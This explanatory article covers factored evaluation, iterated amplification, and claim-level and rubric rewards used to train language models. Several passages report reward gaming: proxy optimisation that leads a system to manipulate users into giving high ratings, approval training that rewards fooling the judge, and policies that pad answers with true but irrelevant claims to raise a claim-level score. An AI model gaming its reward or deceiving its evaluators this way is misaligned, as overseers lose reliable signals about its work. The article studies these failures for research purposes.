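# Claim-level and rubric rewards as a test of factored evaluation

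## Factored evaluation, amplification and rewards made of small checks

Factored evaluation is a proposed method for judging work that is too long or too hard for one judge to assess as a whole. The evaluator splits the judgement into smaller questions, gives each one to a judge who sees little beyond that question, and combines the verdicts. AI safety researchers developed the idea in 2018 and 2019 as a way to train AI systems on tasks whose results nobody can check directly. Developers of large language models have since adopted similar training scores. With a claim-level reward, one model breaks a response into short statements, a model checks each statement separately, and a formula combines the verdicts into a single number. A rubric reward replaces the statements with a list of weighted criteria for the prompt, such as whether the answer mentions the main risk or gives a source for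 the cost.

### Work that nobody can judge whole

A model that learns from an evaluator's verdicts can only be as good as those verdicts. Machine learning needs a training signal, which OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) describes as a way to evaluate how well a system is doing so that it can learn. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can calculate the score in a game of Go, and a person can label an image or judge whether a car is driving well. Neither can adequately evaluate the design of a public transit system, because one person cannot take in enough of the plan to judge it and evidence about how the system performs arrives perhaps ten years later.

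In such cases developers usually fall back on a proxy, something easy to measure that tends to correlate with what they want. Christiano and his co-authors give the example of users' reported satisfaction as a proxy for long-term benefit to society. The two may correlate well enough until a system optimises hard for reported satisfaction. It may then score highest by keeping up false appearances or manipulating users into giving high ratings.

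A model can outdo its evaluator at producing answers, because people can often recognise a good solution that they could not have found. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives the example of a Sudoku, which is much easier to check than to solve. But once the evaluator can no longer tell a better answer from a worse one, more reward means only that the answers look better to the evaluator.

Ought, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, treated this as a problem of delegation. Its 2019 talk *Delegating open-ended cognitive work* describes someone deciding between laser eye surgery and glasses who asks two experts that care only about the scores their answers get. One advises against surgery because the risk of complications outweighs the benefits. The other recommends it because over ten years it will pay for itself in avoided costs and saved time. The asker has no good way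 to choose which expert to reward, because the consequences take years to show and the experts know more than the asker does, which is why the asker consulted them.

### Splitting the work, and splitting the judgement

Ought's response starts from factored cognition, the hypothesis that people or machines can do hard cognitive work by splitting it into many small tasks, each done with little context. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. There are some questions you could answer in 15 minutes with a computer. You could answer more if, during those 15 minutes, you could hand tasks to 100 copies of yourself, each with your abilities and its own 15 minutes, but running so fast that its answers arrive at once. If each copy can also call on 100 copies, there are 10,000 at the second level, and the process can continue. Ought left open which tasks would stay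 out of reach however many levels were added. The depth of the scheme is the number of times a question is split before someone answers the parts directly.

Factored evaluation is factored cognition applied to judging an answer instead of producing one. In the eye surgery case, the asker, a layman, might first want to know which factors matter. One expert offers "fraud, mutations", another "appearance, effectiveness", and the asker may not know which list is better. But the asker can ask which factors come up in the ten most relevant Reddit posts, and which the most recent clinical trial mentions. Anyone can check the answers by reading the posts or the trial report. The asker can then use them to judge the two lists, go on to how surgery and glasses compare on each factor, and finally judge the original yes or no. If the answer to a subquestion is disputed, the asker breaks it down in the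 same way, until the remaining questions can be checked directly.

The judges in this scheme work separately. When Ought (2020) tried it with human participants on arguments about film reviews, each judge saw only one step of an argument. This isolation is necessary to test the hypothesis, because if every judge could read everything, success might come from one person's understanding of the whole argument rather than from splitting it up.

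Ought began with factored generation, where participants split a task in order to do it, and switched to evaluation in March 2019, partly for reasons that bear directly on today's training methods. Ought argued that if experts or machines can already produce good answers, there is no point in rebuilding that ability out of small steps. It specifically hoped to use machine-learning systems trained end to end, so long as someone could evaluate their output. Factored generation had also turned out to need extremely large trees of subtasks for any problem of interesting complexity. Finally, a demonstration of good work is an incomplete guide for a learner that cannot copy it exactly, because the trainer still needs a measure of which imperfect copies are closer. Evaluation provides that measure by ranking whatever the learner produces.

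### Amplification and distillation

The other half of the background is iterated amplification, which Paul Christiano proposed and developed at OpenAI. It alternates between two steps, amplification and distillation. In amplification, an overseer becomes more capable by splitting a question that a model cannot yet answer well, such as "What factors should I consider when choosing between laser eye surgery and glasses?", and delegating the parts to copies of the model. In distillation, the model is trained to do directly what the amplified overseer does slowly.

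1. A person picks subquestions that would help, such as what the Reddit posts discuss and what the clinical trial mentions.
2. Copies of the current model answer the subquestions, each copy working on its own.
3. The person reads the subanswers and uses them to write an answer to the original question.
4. Developers train the model to give that answer straight away, with no subquestions, and then return to the first step with the improved model as the assistant.

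The first three steps are amplification and the fourth is distillation. At first the model's subanswers are useless, so the person can answer only the questions that need no help, and the model learns to copy those answers. Once the model can handle simple questions, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, and so on. At each stage, the amplified overseer needs to be only modestly better than the model alone. Christiano and colleagues remark that if ten copies working together do 10 percent better than one, the signal is still useful, even if the collaboration is wasteful. According to OpenAI, the scheme requires a person who can break a piece of the task into clear smaller pieces and do the smallest pieces unaided.

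In the version of amplification that Christiano and his co-authors tried on toy algorithmic problems, each round contains only one split, and depth comes from repeating the rounds. By the second round, the assistants have already learned from the results of the first, so one further split is roughly equivalent to a two-level tree. With *k* subquestions per split, *n* rounds approximate a tree with *k*ⁿ questions at the bottom, without anyone having to build it. This matters when judging whether a training method is "shallow". A method that splits a response once resembles one round of amplification reasonably well, but whether it resembles the whole proposal depends on whether a second round follows.

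The fourth step can also use reinforcement learning instead of imitation. Christiano and colleagues trained their model to predict the overseer's answers, but they suggested that later work could have the overseer define a reward for the model to maximise, and suspected that many important applications would do this. Ought described factored evaluation as effectively the same as amplification with reinforcement learning in place of distillation. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, calls this variant approval-based amplification, in which the model learns to maximise the approval of a person who has the model's help.

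Hubinger points out that moving from imitation to approval has both a benefit and a risk. A model trained to imitate the overseer learns to give the answer the overseer would have given, whereas one trained to win approval may find ideas that no human would have had. This is a gain if people are better at recognising good ideas than at having them. But the model may equally find answers that are convincing and wrong, because the training directly rewards fooling the judge. This is usually called reward gaming, where the measured reward rises but the quality it stands for does not.

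### Training on a reward

In reinforcement learning, the model writes a response without being shown a correct answer. Something outside the model assigns the response a number, called the reward, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring responses more likely. The model in training is called the policy. In the cases of interest here, it writes its response end to end, without decomposing the task for anyone to inspect. A checker is a model that gives a verdict during training on a claim, a criterion or a whole response (papers also use "verifier", "judge" and "grader"). The overseer is the entire evaluating system: whatever splits the evaluation into smaller checks, the checkers, any documents they consult, and the aggregation rule, which is the formula or judgement that turns many verdicts into one reward.

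A raw reward is hard to learn from, because a score of 0.7 might be excellent on one prompt and poor on another. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, deals with this by comparing responses to the same prompt. The policy writes several responses, the overseer scores each, and the training program computes for each response *i* an advantage

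*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *m*) / *s*

where *r*ᵢ is the response's reward, *m* is the average reward in the group and *s* is the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. A positive advantage makes the text of that response more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Earlier methods commonly trained a second network to predict what score to expect on a prompt, and the group's average does that job here.

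Suppose the policy writes four answers to the question about factors, and the reward is the share of an answer's claims that the checker finds supported. The rewards are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6. Their average is 0.7 and their standard deviation is about 0.12, so the advantages are roughly +1.6, 0, −0.8 and −0.8. The update pushes the probability of the first answer up and that of the last two down, and the second answer contributes nothing to it.

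If the checker is too generous by the same amount on all four answers, the advantages do not change, so a uniformly lenient checker does little harm until its scores bunch together at the top. When all the rewards in a group are equal, there is nothing to learn from that group. A checker that is generous only towards some answers, such as those with many vague statements, changes which answers come out above average. Because GRPO compares answers, it is also closer to factored evaluation than it may first appear. Ought's judges chose between two answers, and Ought invited its audience to imagine these as two samples from a language model, with the judge's choice as the reward. GRPO also works from differences between samples, though its overseer usually scores each sample separately and the formula computes the differences.

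### Only the overseer need decompose

A policy writes an ordinary response in one go. An overseer splits the response into pieces, checks them and combines the verdicts into a reward. Reinforcement learning then moves the policy towards responses that score well. The overseer does all the splitting, and only during training.

This arrangement bears on a practical objection to building AI out of decomposed work. The objection is that a system that splits each question, delegates the parts and combines the results is slow, and loses whatever depends on seeing the whole problem at once. A system trained end to end has neither handicap, so developers will deploy it even if the decomposed system is safer. The handicaps are hard to dispute. Christiano and colleagues themselves say that solving the pieces of an interesting problem independently can be much less efficient than treating it as a whole,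 and Hubinger raises the possibility that trees of people consulting one another cannot reproduce intuitive flashes of insight.

The objection is much weaker if only the overseer decomposes. Christiano and colleagues stress that their trained model has no recursive structure, because training discards the decomposition, and that the model may solve the task in an entirely different, holistic way. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post that summarises Christiano's scheme, states the aim as a system that stays aligned with its user's interests and matches state-of-the-art performance when it runs. Claim-level rewards fit this pattern. If the policy writes eight responses of twenty claims each during training, the overseer has to produce 160 verdicts for a single prompt, but the person who later uses the model waits only for one response.

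Hubinger distinguishes two kinds of competitiveness. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system can do what people want from advanced AI, and training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead could do the training without losing that lead. Keeping decomposition out of the policy removes its overhead from the finished system, but training still requires those 160 verdicts, and a developer who skips them will train faster. Performance may also suffer. If the policy has a real insight whose value shows only in the response as a whole, an overseer that looks at fragments may give it no credit, and training will then not encourage it. The approach still depends on the hypothesis that small pieces suffice, though now for judging the work rather than doing it, where Ought had reason to think the hypothesis more plausible.

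Part of the original appeal of factored cognition was that people could inspect the reasoning, and claim-level rewards also lose this safety benefit. A later tutorial under the same title, Ought's *Factored Cognition*, contrasts process-based systems, whose reasoning steps people supervise directly, with outcome-based systems, which learn end to end from supervision of their final results. A policy that learns from claim-level rewards is outcome-based, because the overseer examines its output in detail but learns nothing about how the policy arrived at it.

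Even as a form of factored evaluation, such training may fall short of the proposal in five respects:

- Most claim-level rewards split a response once and judge the parts directly, while the proposal lets a hard subquestion split again.
- A fixed formula, often close to an average, usually combines the verdicts, whereas in amplification a person or model weighs the subanswers and can ask how they bear on one another.
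- The checker may owe its accuracy to search results or a reference document that the policy did not have, in which case the splitting has contributed less than it seems.
- The checker may be as capable as the policy or more so, and then its success is weak evidence that a weaker overseer could supervise a stronger model.
- Developers may stop after one training run without bringing the improved policy back as the next checker, and in that case nothing plays the part of amplification's second round.

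## How a response becomes a claim-level reward

A claim-level reward usually involves two steps besides splitting, checking and combining. A model makes each claim understandable on its own, and the overseer searches for evidence on it. Researchers built most of this pipeline to measure how accurate language models are and only later used it for training. The order matters because a policy can exploit flaws that hardly affect a measurement.

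### From a response to a list of verdicts

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced the basic measure in *FActScore*. They asked language models for biographies of 183 people, then paid freelancers to break each biography into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and to look for every fact in Wikipedia. Sentences were too coarse a unit because the average ChatGPT sentence held 4.4 facts, and 40 percent of sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. A biography's score, called its factual precision, is the share of its facts that Wikipedia supports. ChatGPT averaged 58 percent. Min and colleagues acknowledge that the score weights every fact equally and that a biography consisting of one safe fact gets 100 percent.

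A claim taken out of its text can be hard to check on its own. FActScore's extractor produced the claim "His notable film credits include The Game" from a biography of Lanny Flaherty, and nobody can check it without knowing whose credits they are. SAFE, a tool that Wei and colleagues released in 2024, added steps in which a model rewrites vague references and discards irrelevant claims. SAFE ran on GPT-3.5 and Google Search, according to *HalluLens* (2025), and its designers meant it for subjects well beyond biography.

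*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) showed that SAFE still extracted too much. SAFE's claims included "3.2 is a number". It also listed separately that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and that it is one of the best in the world, so a single error or success could count several times. The paper's own tool, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, each describing one event or state with the necessary details of time and place. The extractor reads one sentence at a time, with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can replace "his" with a name while extracting claims.

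VeriScore therefore didn't need SAFE's rewriting step. It also dropped the relevance check, which was slow and threw out claims worth checking. Song and colleagues asked human raters which system's list of claims contained less unverifiable material, and the raters chose VeriScore's over SAFE's in 93 percent of comparisons. The raters weren't asked whether a list would make a good reward, and the lack of a relevance check became a problem once that mattered.

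VeriScore uses each claim as a Google query and collects the title, link and snippet of up to ten results. A claim passes only if these results support every part of it. When people applied the same standard to 320 claims, they judged 55 percent supported, 3 percent contradicted and 42 percent undecided. Contradictions were so rare that Song and colleagues merged them with the undecided cases under the label "unsupported". Most of VeriScore's rejections are therefore claims that could not be settled from a few search snippets. For example, the claim that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era was left unsettled because no snippet mentioned the stuffed tigers and the era together.

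Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, compared VeriScore's verdicts with human labels on 300 claims. Where their two annotators agreed, VeriScore was right about 97 percent of the claims it accepted but only 65 percent of those it rejected. A reward based on VeriScore would therefore seldom credit a bad claim but quite often reject a good one. True but poorly documented facts are probably more likely to be rejected, and a policy can learn to avoid them. Amatya and colleagues also tried checking biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search, which lowered precision by about twenty points and changed the ranking of the models they were comparing.

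The last step before training is to combine the verdicts into a score. If *F* of a response's *T* claims are supported, its precision is *F*/*T*. To discourage very short answers, SAFE and VeriScore take the harmonic mean of precision and a form of recall, *F*/*K* capped at 1, where *K* is the number of supported claims a complete answer should contain. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values. If *K* is 20, an answer with 10 claims, all supported, has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and a combined score of 0.67. Nobody knows the right *K* for a question, so VeriScore uses the median number of claims that a set of models produced on similar questions. Amatya and colleagues found that changing that set could move the score of identical responses by more than 0.1.

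### From measurement to training data

FActScore also has an automatic version, in which a model checks the facts, and its best variants came within two percentage points of the human scores. That figure compares averages over many biographies, in which mistakes in opposite directions cancel. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT judged individual facts better than a small Llama-based checker, but the small checker gave more accurate averages for two of the three systems they tested. Most of ChatGPT's mistakes were in the same direction, marking unsupported facts as "supported". ChatGPT might still be the better choice for training with GRPO, where a uniform bias does little harm.

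*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) turned FActScore's verdicts into training data for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one more likely relative to the worse. The model wrote ten biographies of each person, giving up to 45 pairs. GPT-3.5 extracted the claims, and a small Llama model trained for fact-checking compared them with Wikipedia. The biography with the higher precision was preferred in each pair. The trained 7-billion-parameter model made 58 percent fewer factual errors in biographies than Llama-2-chat, Meta's chat version of the same model, and 40 percent fewer in answers to medical questions.

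Both biographies in each pair came from the model in training, which turned out to be important. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) gave the same model retrieved documents, which raised its FActScore from 39 to 55 percent, and used the improved biographies as the preferred examples. After training on those pairs, the model scored 24 percent when it wrote without documents. It scored 42 percent when they used FActScore to choose the preferred examples from its own unaided attempts. Lin and colleagues suggest that the retrieved facts were new to the model, so it learned to assert things it did not know. The experiment is small, but its result agrees with Ought's argument for ranking a learner's own attempts instead of giving it demonstrations.

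Lin and colleagues also saw that training for factual accuracy could make responses worse in other ways. They separately scored how well each response followed the user's instruction, and discarded any pair in which the two scores differed too much. They reported a gain of 5.6 points in FActScore over standard training, with no loss of helpfulness. Amatya and colleagues retrained the models and reproduced the gain in accuracy, but a judge preferred the new model's answers to the standard model's only 37.7 percent of the time, compared with the published 51.2 percent. They had to replace reward models and a judge that were unavailable, which may explain part of the gap.

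A fixed set of pairs reduces the amount of checking, because the overseer scores each response once, before training. It also limits exploitation, since the checker does not score new responses from the policy during training. Some methods moved partway towards a live reward. *FactAlign* (2024), for instance, periodically sampled new responses from the model during training, and it saved money in evaluation by replacing SAFE's Google searches with a Wikipedia retriever.

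### A reward computed during training

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, put the checker inside the training loop. Their policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, where most of the team works. Another model wrote 7,000 factual questions for the training, such as how saltwater intrusion barriers protect coastal aquifers. For 3,000 of them, Llama wrote ten responses each, with a passage of reasoning before the answer. VeriScore picked the most precise response, and the model learned to imitate it. The other 4,000 questions were for reinforcement learning. The policy wrote four responses to each, and every response received the reward

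*R* = *F*/(*T* + 1) + *λ* log(1 + *F*) + *μ* · 1[answer preferred to the reference answer]

where *F* is again the number of supported claims and *T* the total. A response in the wrong format received −1 instead. The checkers read only the answer, so the reasoning counted only through its effect on the answer.

The first term is precision with 1 added to the denominator, which avoids a division by zero when an answer contains no claims. Amatya and colleagues point out that the extra 1 also favours longer answers. One supported claim out of one scores 0.5, ten out of ten score 0.91, and fifty out of fifty score 0.98. The second term rewards detail, and its logarithm makes each further supported claim worth less than the one before. The third term is a bonus for relevance and general quality. The untrained Llama writes its own answer to the question, and the policy receives *μ* if Llama judges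 the policy's answer to be better, or 0 otherwise. Llama is instructed to disregard factual accuracy and length when it compares the two.

Adding a claim raises the expected value of the first term exactly when the chance that the checker will support it is greater than *F*/(*T* + 1). For an answer with 30 of 40 claims supported, that value is 0.73, so adding a claim with a two-in-three chance of passing lowers the expected reward. The reward therefore favors omitting details that the policy is likely to get wrong. Chen and colleagues print two answers about Bellevue Hospital in New York that fit this pattern. The untrained model invented a founder and a number of annual emergency visits, and the trained model left both out.

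Chen and colleagues updated the policy with a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. Their reward combines forty separate verdicts into one number, so every word of a response shares the same advantage. If a response scores better than its group, training reinforces its false claims along with its true ones, and the false ones become less likely only over many responses. *FARCA* (2026) describes a more precise method, in which the extractor returns the exact words that express each claim and training applies the verdict only to those words.

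After training, average precision on six benchmarks of long factual answers rose from 45.0 to 68.1 percent, and the number of supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 29.0. GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's 54.4 percent of the time. Precision improved on every benchmark. The largest gain, from 22.2 to 54.8 percent, was on Factory-Hard, a set of questions chosen for their difficulty. Factory-Hard was also the only benchmark where the judge favored the untrained model, with the trained model's win rate at 47.1 percent.

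Live training accounts for only part of the precision. The imitation stage alone reached 55.9 percent, and continuing from there with DPO on fixed pairs raised it to 67.8 percent, almost the same as with the live reward. But the DPO version's win rate was only 37.8 percent. Its pairs were chosen for precision, with no relevance bonus, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of checking responses live.

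### True claims that do not answer the question

In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked their model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and instead gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and had high precision, but it contained almost nothing about Wildes.

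Chen and colleagues trained versions with different weights on the terms of the reward to see how much each term contributed. The figures are averages over the six benchmarks, and the win rate is again against the untrained model.

| Terms in the reward | *λ* | *μ* | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
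| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision, relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

With precision alone, the model became much more accurate, but its answers did worse with the judge. Adding the detail term further improved both precision and the number of supported claims, but the win rate fell to 36.9 percent. The model could make more claims without losing precision by adding general statements that were true but less pertinent to the question. By those two factual measures alone, this version was the best of the six.

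The relevance bonus brought the win rate back above 50 percent, and the main results come from the version with that bonus and no detail term. Raising *λ* to 0.1 produced many more supported claims, but also more unsupported ones and a win rate of 45.7 percent. The extra errors are expected from the algebra. For the answer with 30 of 40 claims supported, another claim is worth adding if its chance of being supported is above 0.73, and a *λ* of 0.1 lowers that threshold to about 0.65.

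An invented example shows how small the relevance bonus is. Let *λ* be 0.01 and *μ* 0.1, and suppose the policy writes two answers about Leon Wildes. The first keeps to his life and career. The checker supports 30 of its 40 claims, and the judge prefers it to the reference answer:

30/41 + 0.01 × log 31 + 0.1 ≈ 0.73 + 0.03 + 0.10 ≈ 0.87

The second moves on to immigration law after one sentence. All 50 of its claims pass, and the judge prefers the reference answer, so there is no bonus:

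50/51 + 0.01 × log 51 ≈ 0.98 + 0.04 = 1.02

In a group of these two, the average is about 0.94, and the update makes the answer about immigration law more likely. The bonus would have to exceed about 0.25 to reverse the order.

Yet a bonus of 0.1 did help in training, probably because four answers from the same policy tend to be similar. If their precision differs by only a few hundredths, the bonus determines which gets the highest reward. The bonus protects less against padding, because adding true but irrelevant statements to an answer carries no penalty as long as the judge still prefers it. Adding ten such statements to the first answer above would raise its reward from 0.87 to 0.92.

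Amatya and colleagues found this pattern when they rebuilt the reward. Even with the relevance term included, the reward rose with the amount of "filler" in a biography, their term for true claims that do not address the prompt. Filler appeared in 36 percent of the biographies written by the model they trained with this reward. Other methods that produced long answers had as much filler or more, so this does not show that the reward taught the model to pad. Only 55 percent of the claims that the labelling model removed as irrelevant were actually irrelevant, so the true amount of filler is probably lower.

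### The cost of checking every claim

Checking claims was expensive from the start. Min and colleagues paid about $4 per biography for human checking. Song and colleagues spent $1,038 to score 400 responses with commercial models, or about $2.60 each, before they trained cheaper open models to do the work. For a live reward, time was a bigger obstacle than money. The original VeriScore took about two minutes per response. One pass through 4,000 questions with four responses each requires 16,000 scores, which would take about 22 days if run one at a time.

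Chen and colleagues cut the time to under five seconds by extracting claims from all the sentences at once, sending out the searches without waiting for each to return, and checking all the claims together. The factored design makes this parallel work possible because no verdict depends on another. But the models that extracted and checked claims ran on 32 H100 GPUs, Nvidia's data-centre chips, and training the policy and generating its responses took 40 more.

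Two later designs save effort by separating the work less strictly. *VeriFastScore* (2025) uses one trained model to extract and verify claims together. *EAVer* (2026) trains a single model to group the claims in a response, decide what to search for and reuse evidence from one claim to the next. Neither keeps the judges isolated as Ought's scheme does. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) saves effort by giving up live searching. During training, it scores claims with a checklist of facts prepared in advance and a model trained to estimate truthfulness.

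### How far the results hold up

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on automatic tools for both training and evaluation, with no human checks, because having people check long answers costs too much. They also acknowledge that training against VeriScore may have fitted the model to VeriScore's quirks, so they evaluated the finished model with the original VeriScore and its own checking models, and with GPT-4o as judge in place of Llama. This guards against a policy that has learned the weaknesses of one checker, but it offers less protection against weaknesses in the method itself, since both versions of VeriScore extract the same kind of claim, rely on search snippets and ignore relevance.

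Two other teams have since tried the reward. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used it as a baseline for a new method and measured VeriScore's combination of precision and recall on five benchmarks. The average score rose from 61.5 to 68.0 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 67.5 to 69.2 for Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. It fell slightly for the smaller Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B.

Amatya and colleagues saw a much smaller gain. Precision on biographies rose from 35.8 to 36.9 percent, the number of supported claims fell, and the reward stayed flat during training. They trained only a small set of added weights, for a tenth of the published number of steps, and they describe the run as a test of a tenth of the budget rather than of the method. The evidence for the 23-point gain therefore still comes from the original run. Luo and colleagues' result with Llama is the best independent evidence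 that the reward works, and their results with the smaller Qwen models suggest that the benefit depends on which model is trained.

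## How a rubric becomes a reward

A claim-level reward splits a response into claims and can score only what the response contains, so the answer about Leon Wildes could score well while saying almost nothing about him. A rubric reward instead splits the standard for judging responses into a list of what a good answer should contain or avoid. An expert or a model writes the list, usually before any response exists, and a checker marks each response against it.

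Developers use rubrics mainly where no program can check the answer, as with medical advice. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, says they also help where a program can check it. In mathematics, a reward for the correct final answer gives full marks to a lucky guess, while a rubric can penalise the faulty reasoning behind it.

### Who writes the criteria

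Clinicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations for testing language models. Few developers can afford expert-written criteria for training data, so a model usually writes the rubric. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions with reference answers. They gave each question and its answer to GPT-4o or o3-mini, two OpenAI models, and asked for 7 to 20 criteria. The models wrote 7.5 on average. Each criterion had to be self-contained, so that a checker could apply it without specialist knowledge or outside information.

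One of the medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. GPT-4o turned this answer into seven criteria, one of which requires the response to recommend about 150 mEq. Because that criterion already includes the difficult medical decision, the checker only has to look for the number.

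One science question asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and its reference answer is only a single sentence naming ethanol. The rubric still has seven criteria, so most of them must come from the model's own knowledge and the wording of the question. The question mentions "immulcifiers", a non-existent substance whose name is apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers", and one criterion labelled important requires an explanation of how immulcifiers affect solubility. A policy could lose marks for pointing out the mistake.

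Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, drew their criteria from the user's instruction, so they needed no reference answers. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a large open model from Alibaba, wrote checklists for 130,000 requests that people had sent to chatbots. The researchers compared two methods. In the direct method, the model extracts a list of yes-or-no requirements from the instruction. In the candidate-based method, smaller models first answer the request, and the large model then lists the ways such answers can fail, rating each requirement's importance from 0 to 100.

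When the researchers rated 50 checklists by hand, candidate-based checklists scored 90 for keeping to one requirement per item, and direct checklists scored 68. Training on candidate-based checklists also produced a better model. It satisfied every constraint 75.3 percent of the time on FollowBench, a test of instructions with several constraints, compared with 72.8 percent after training on direct checklists. Seeing how real answers go wrong apparently helps the checklist's author decide what to require.

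In early experiments, Viswanathan and colleagues found that the policy sometimes wrote a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself. So they added a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly, stay on topic, and use a suitable tone. This requirement serves much the same purpose as the relevance bonus in Chen and colleagues' claim-level reward.

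### From marks to a score

The next step is to decide how much each criterion counts. Gunjal and colleagues' rubric writer labels each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and the researchers chose a weight for each label by hand: 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. The checker gives criterion *j* a mark *c*ⱼ of 1 if the response satisfies it and 0 if not. With weights *w*ⱼ, the reward is

*r* = (*w*₁*c*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*c*ₖ) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₖ)

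Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, however many criteria the rubric has. The table below applies the formula to three invented responses, using shortened versions of three of the bicarbonate criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
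| Notes that the blood test shows severe acidosis | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward | | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Response A gives the right dose but no reasons. Response B explains the danger of overcorrection well but then recommends 400 mEq. They receive the same reward because good explanations can compensate for a wrong dose. If A, B and a third response with a higher reward form a GRPO group, their advantages are about −0.7, −0.7 and +1.4, and training discourages A and B equally.

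Gunjal and colleagues say they phrase pitfalls positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", so that a response earns the weight by avoiding the mistake. But the pitfall in their printed bicarbonate rubric reads "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection", which describes the mistake. If a checker took those words literally and the formula added 0.9, the response would score higher for leaving out the risks.

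*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source toolkit for rubric evaluation, instead gives mistakes negative weights, divides by the total of the positive weights alone, and raises any score below zero to zero. When the marks agree, the choice matters little for GRPO, because one score is the other shifted and rescaled, and computing the advantage removes both changes. The exception is when the floor at zero gives the same score to two bad responses that would otherwise score differently.

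The checker can mark the criteria separately or together. With 16 responses and an average of 7.5 criteria, separate marking requires 120 verdicts per prompt. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend separate marking because when a judge considers several qualities at once, its view of one tends to affect its ratings of the others. To mark the criteria together, a judge sees the whole rubric, including the labels, and gives a single rating from 1 to 10. This requires only 16 verdicts and no formula to combine marks, but nobody can see how the judge weighed the criteria. With either method, the checker may also have a source document that the policy never sees, as in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*.

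Viswanathan and colleagues had a 72-billion-parameter judge model score each requirement from 0 to 100, and averaged 25 such scores to reduce noise. When a program could check a requirement, such as whether a text contains the letter R three times, the judge model also wrote that program. They then gave the program's result (0 or 100) the same weight as the judge's average score.

### Training with a rubric instead of a plain rating

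Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using GRPO with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In their main baseline, the judge rated each response from 1 to 10 without a rubric. When the judge instead read the rubric and gave one rating, the trained model scored up to 31 percent higher in relative terms on HealthBench, and up to 7 percent higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. This method also did better overall than marking each rubric item separately and taking a weighted sum, which they call potentially brittle because the weights are hard to tune. Ambiguous pitfall items may have contributed to this difference, since a judge reading the full rubric can work out what a badly phrased item means.

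Four criteria, such as "the response is concise and to the point", did worse when applied to every prompt than rubrics written for each question. The benefit of a rubric therefore depends on having criteria specific to the question.

A second experiment helps separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer it was based on. Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. In every rubric version, the judge saw the rubric and gave one rating.

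| What the judge had besides the prompt and response | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9 |
| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| A rubric that a model wrote without the reference answer | 32.0 |
| A rubric that clinicians wrote | 34.8 |
| A rubric that a model wrote from the reference answer | 35.9 |

A rubric written without a reference answer helped the judge about as much as the reference answer alone. Gunjal and colleagues describe even this rubric as significantly better, but the gap is 0.3 points. Using the reference to write the rubric added about four more points.

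The rubric writer's ability mattered less than one might expect. Without reference answers, GPT-4o's rubrics led to a score of 34.2 percent. Rubrics from Qwen-7B-Instruct, a model the same size as the policy, led to 31.9 percent, still eight points higher than using a judge with no rubric. A model that small is unlikely to have supplied much medical knowledge that GPT-4o-mini lacked, so some of the gain probably came from writing down separate requirements.

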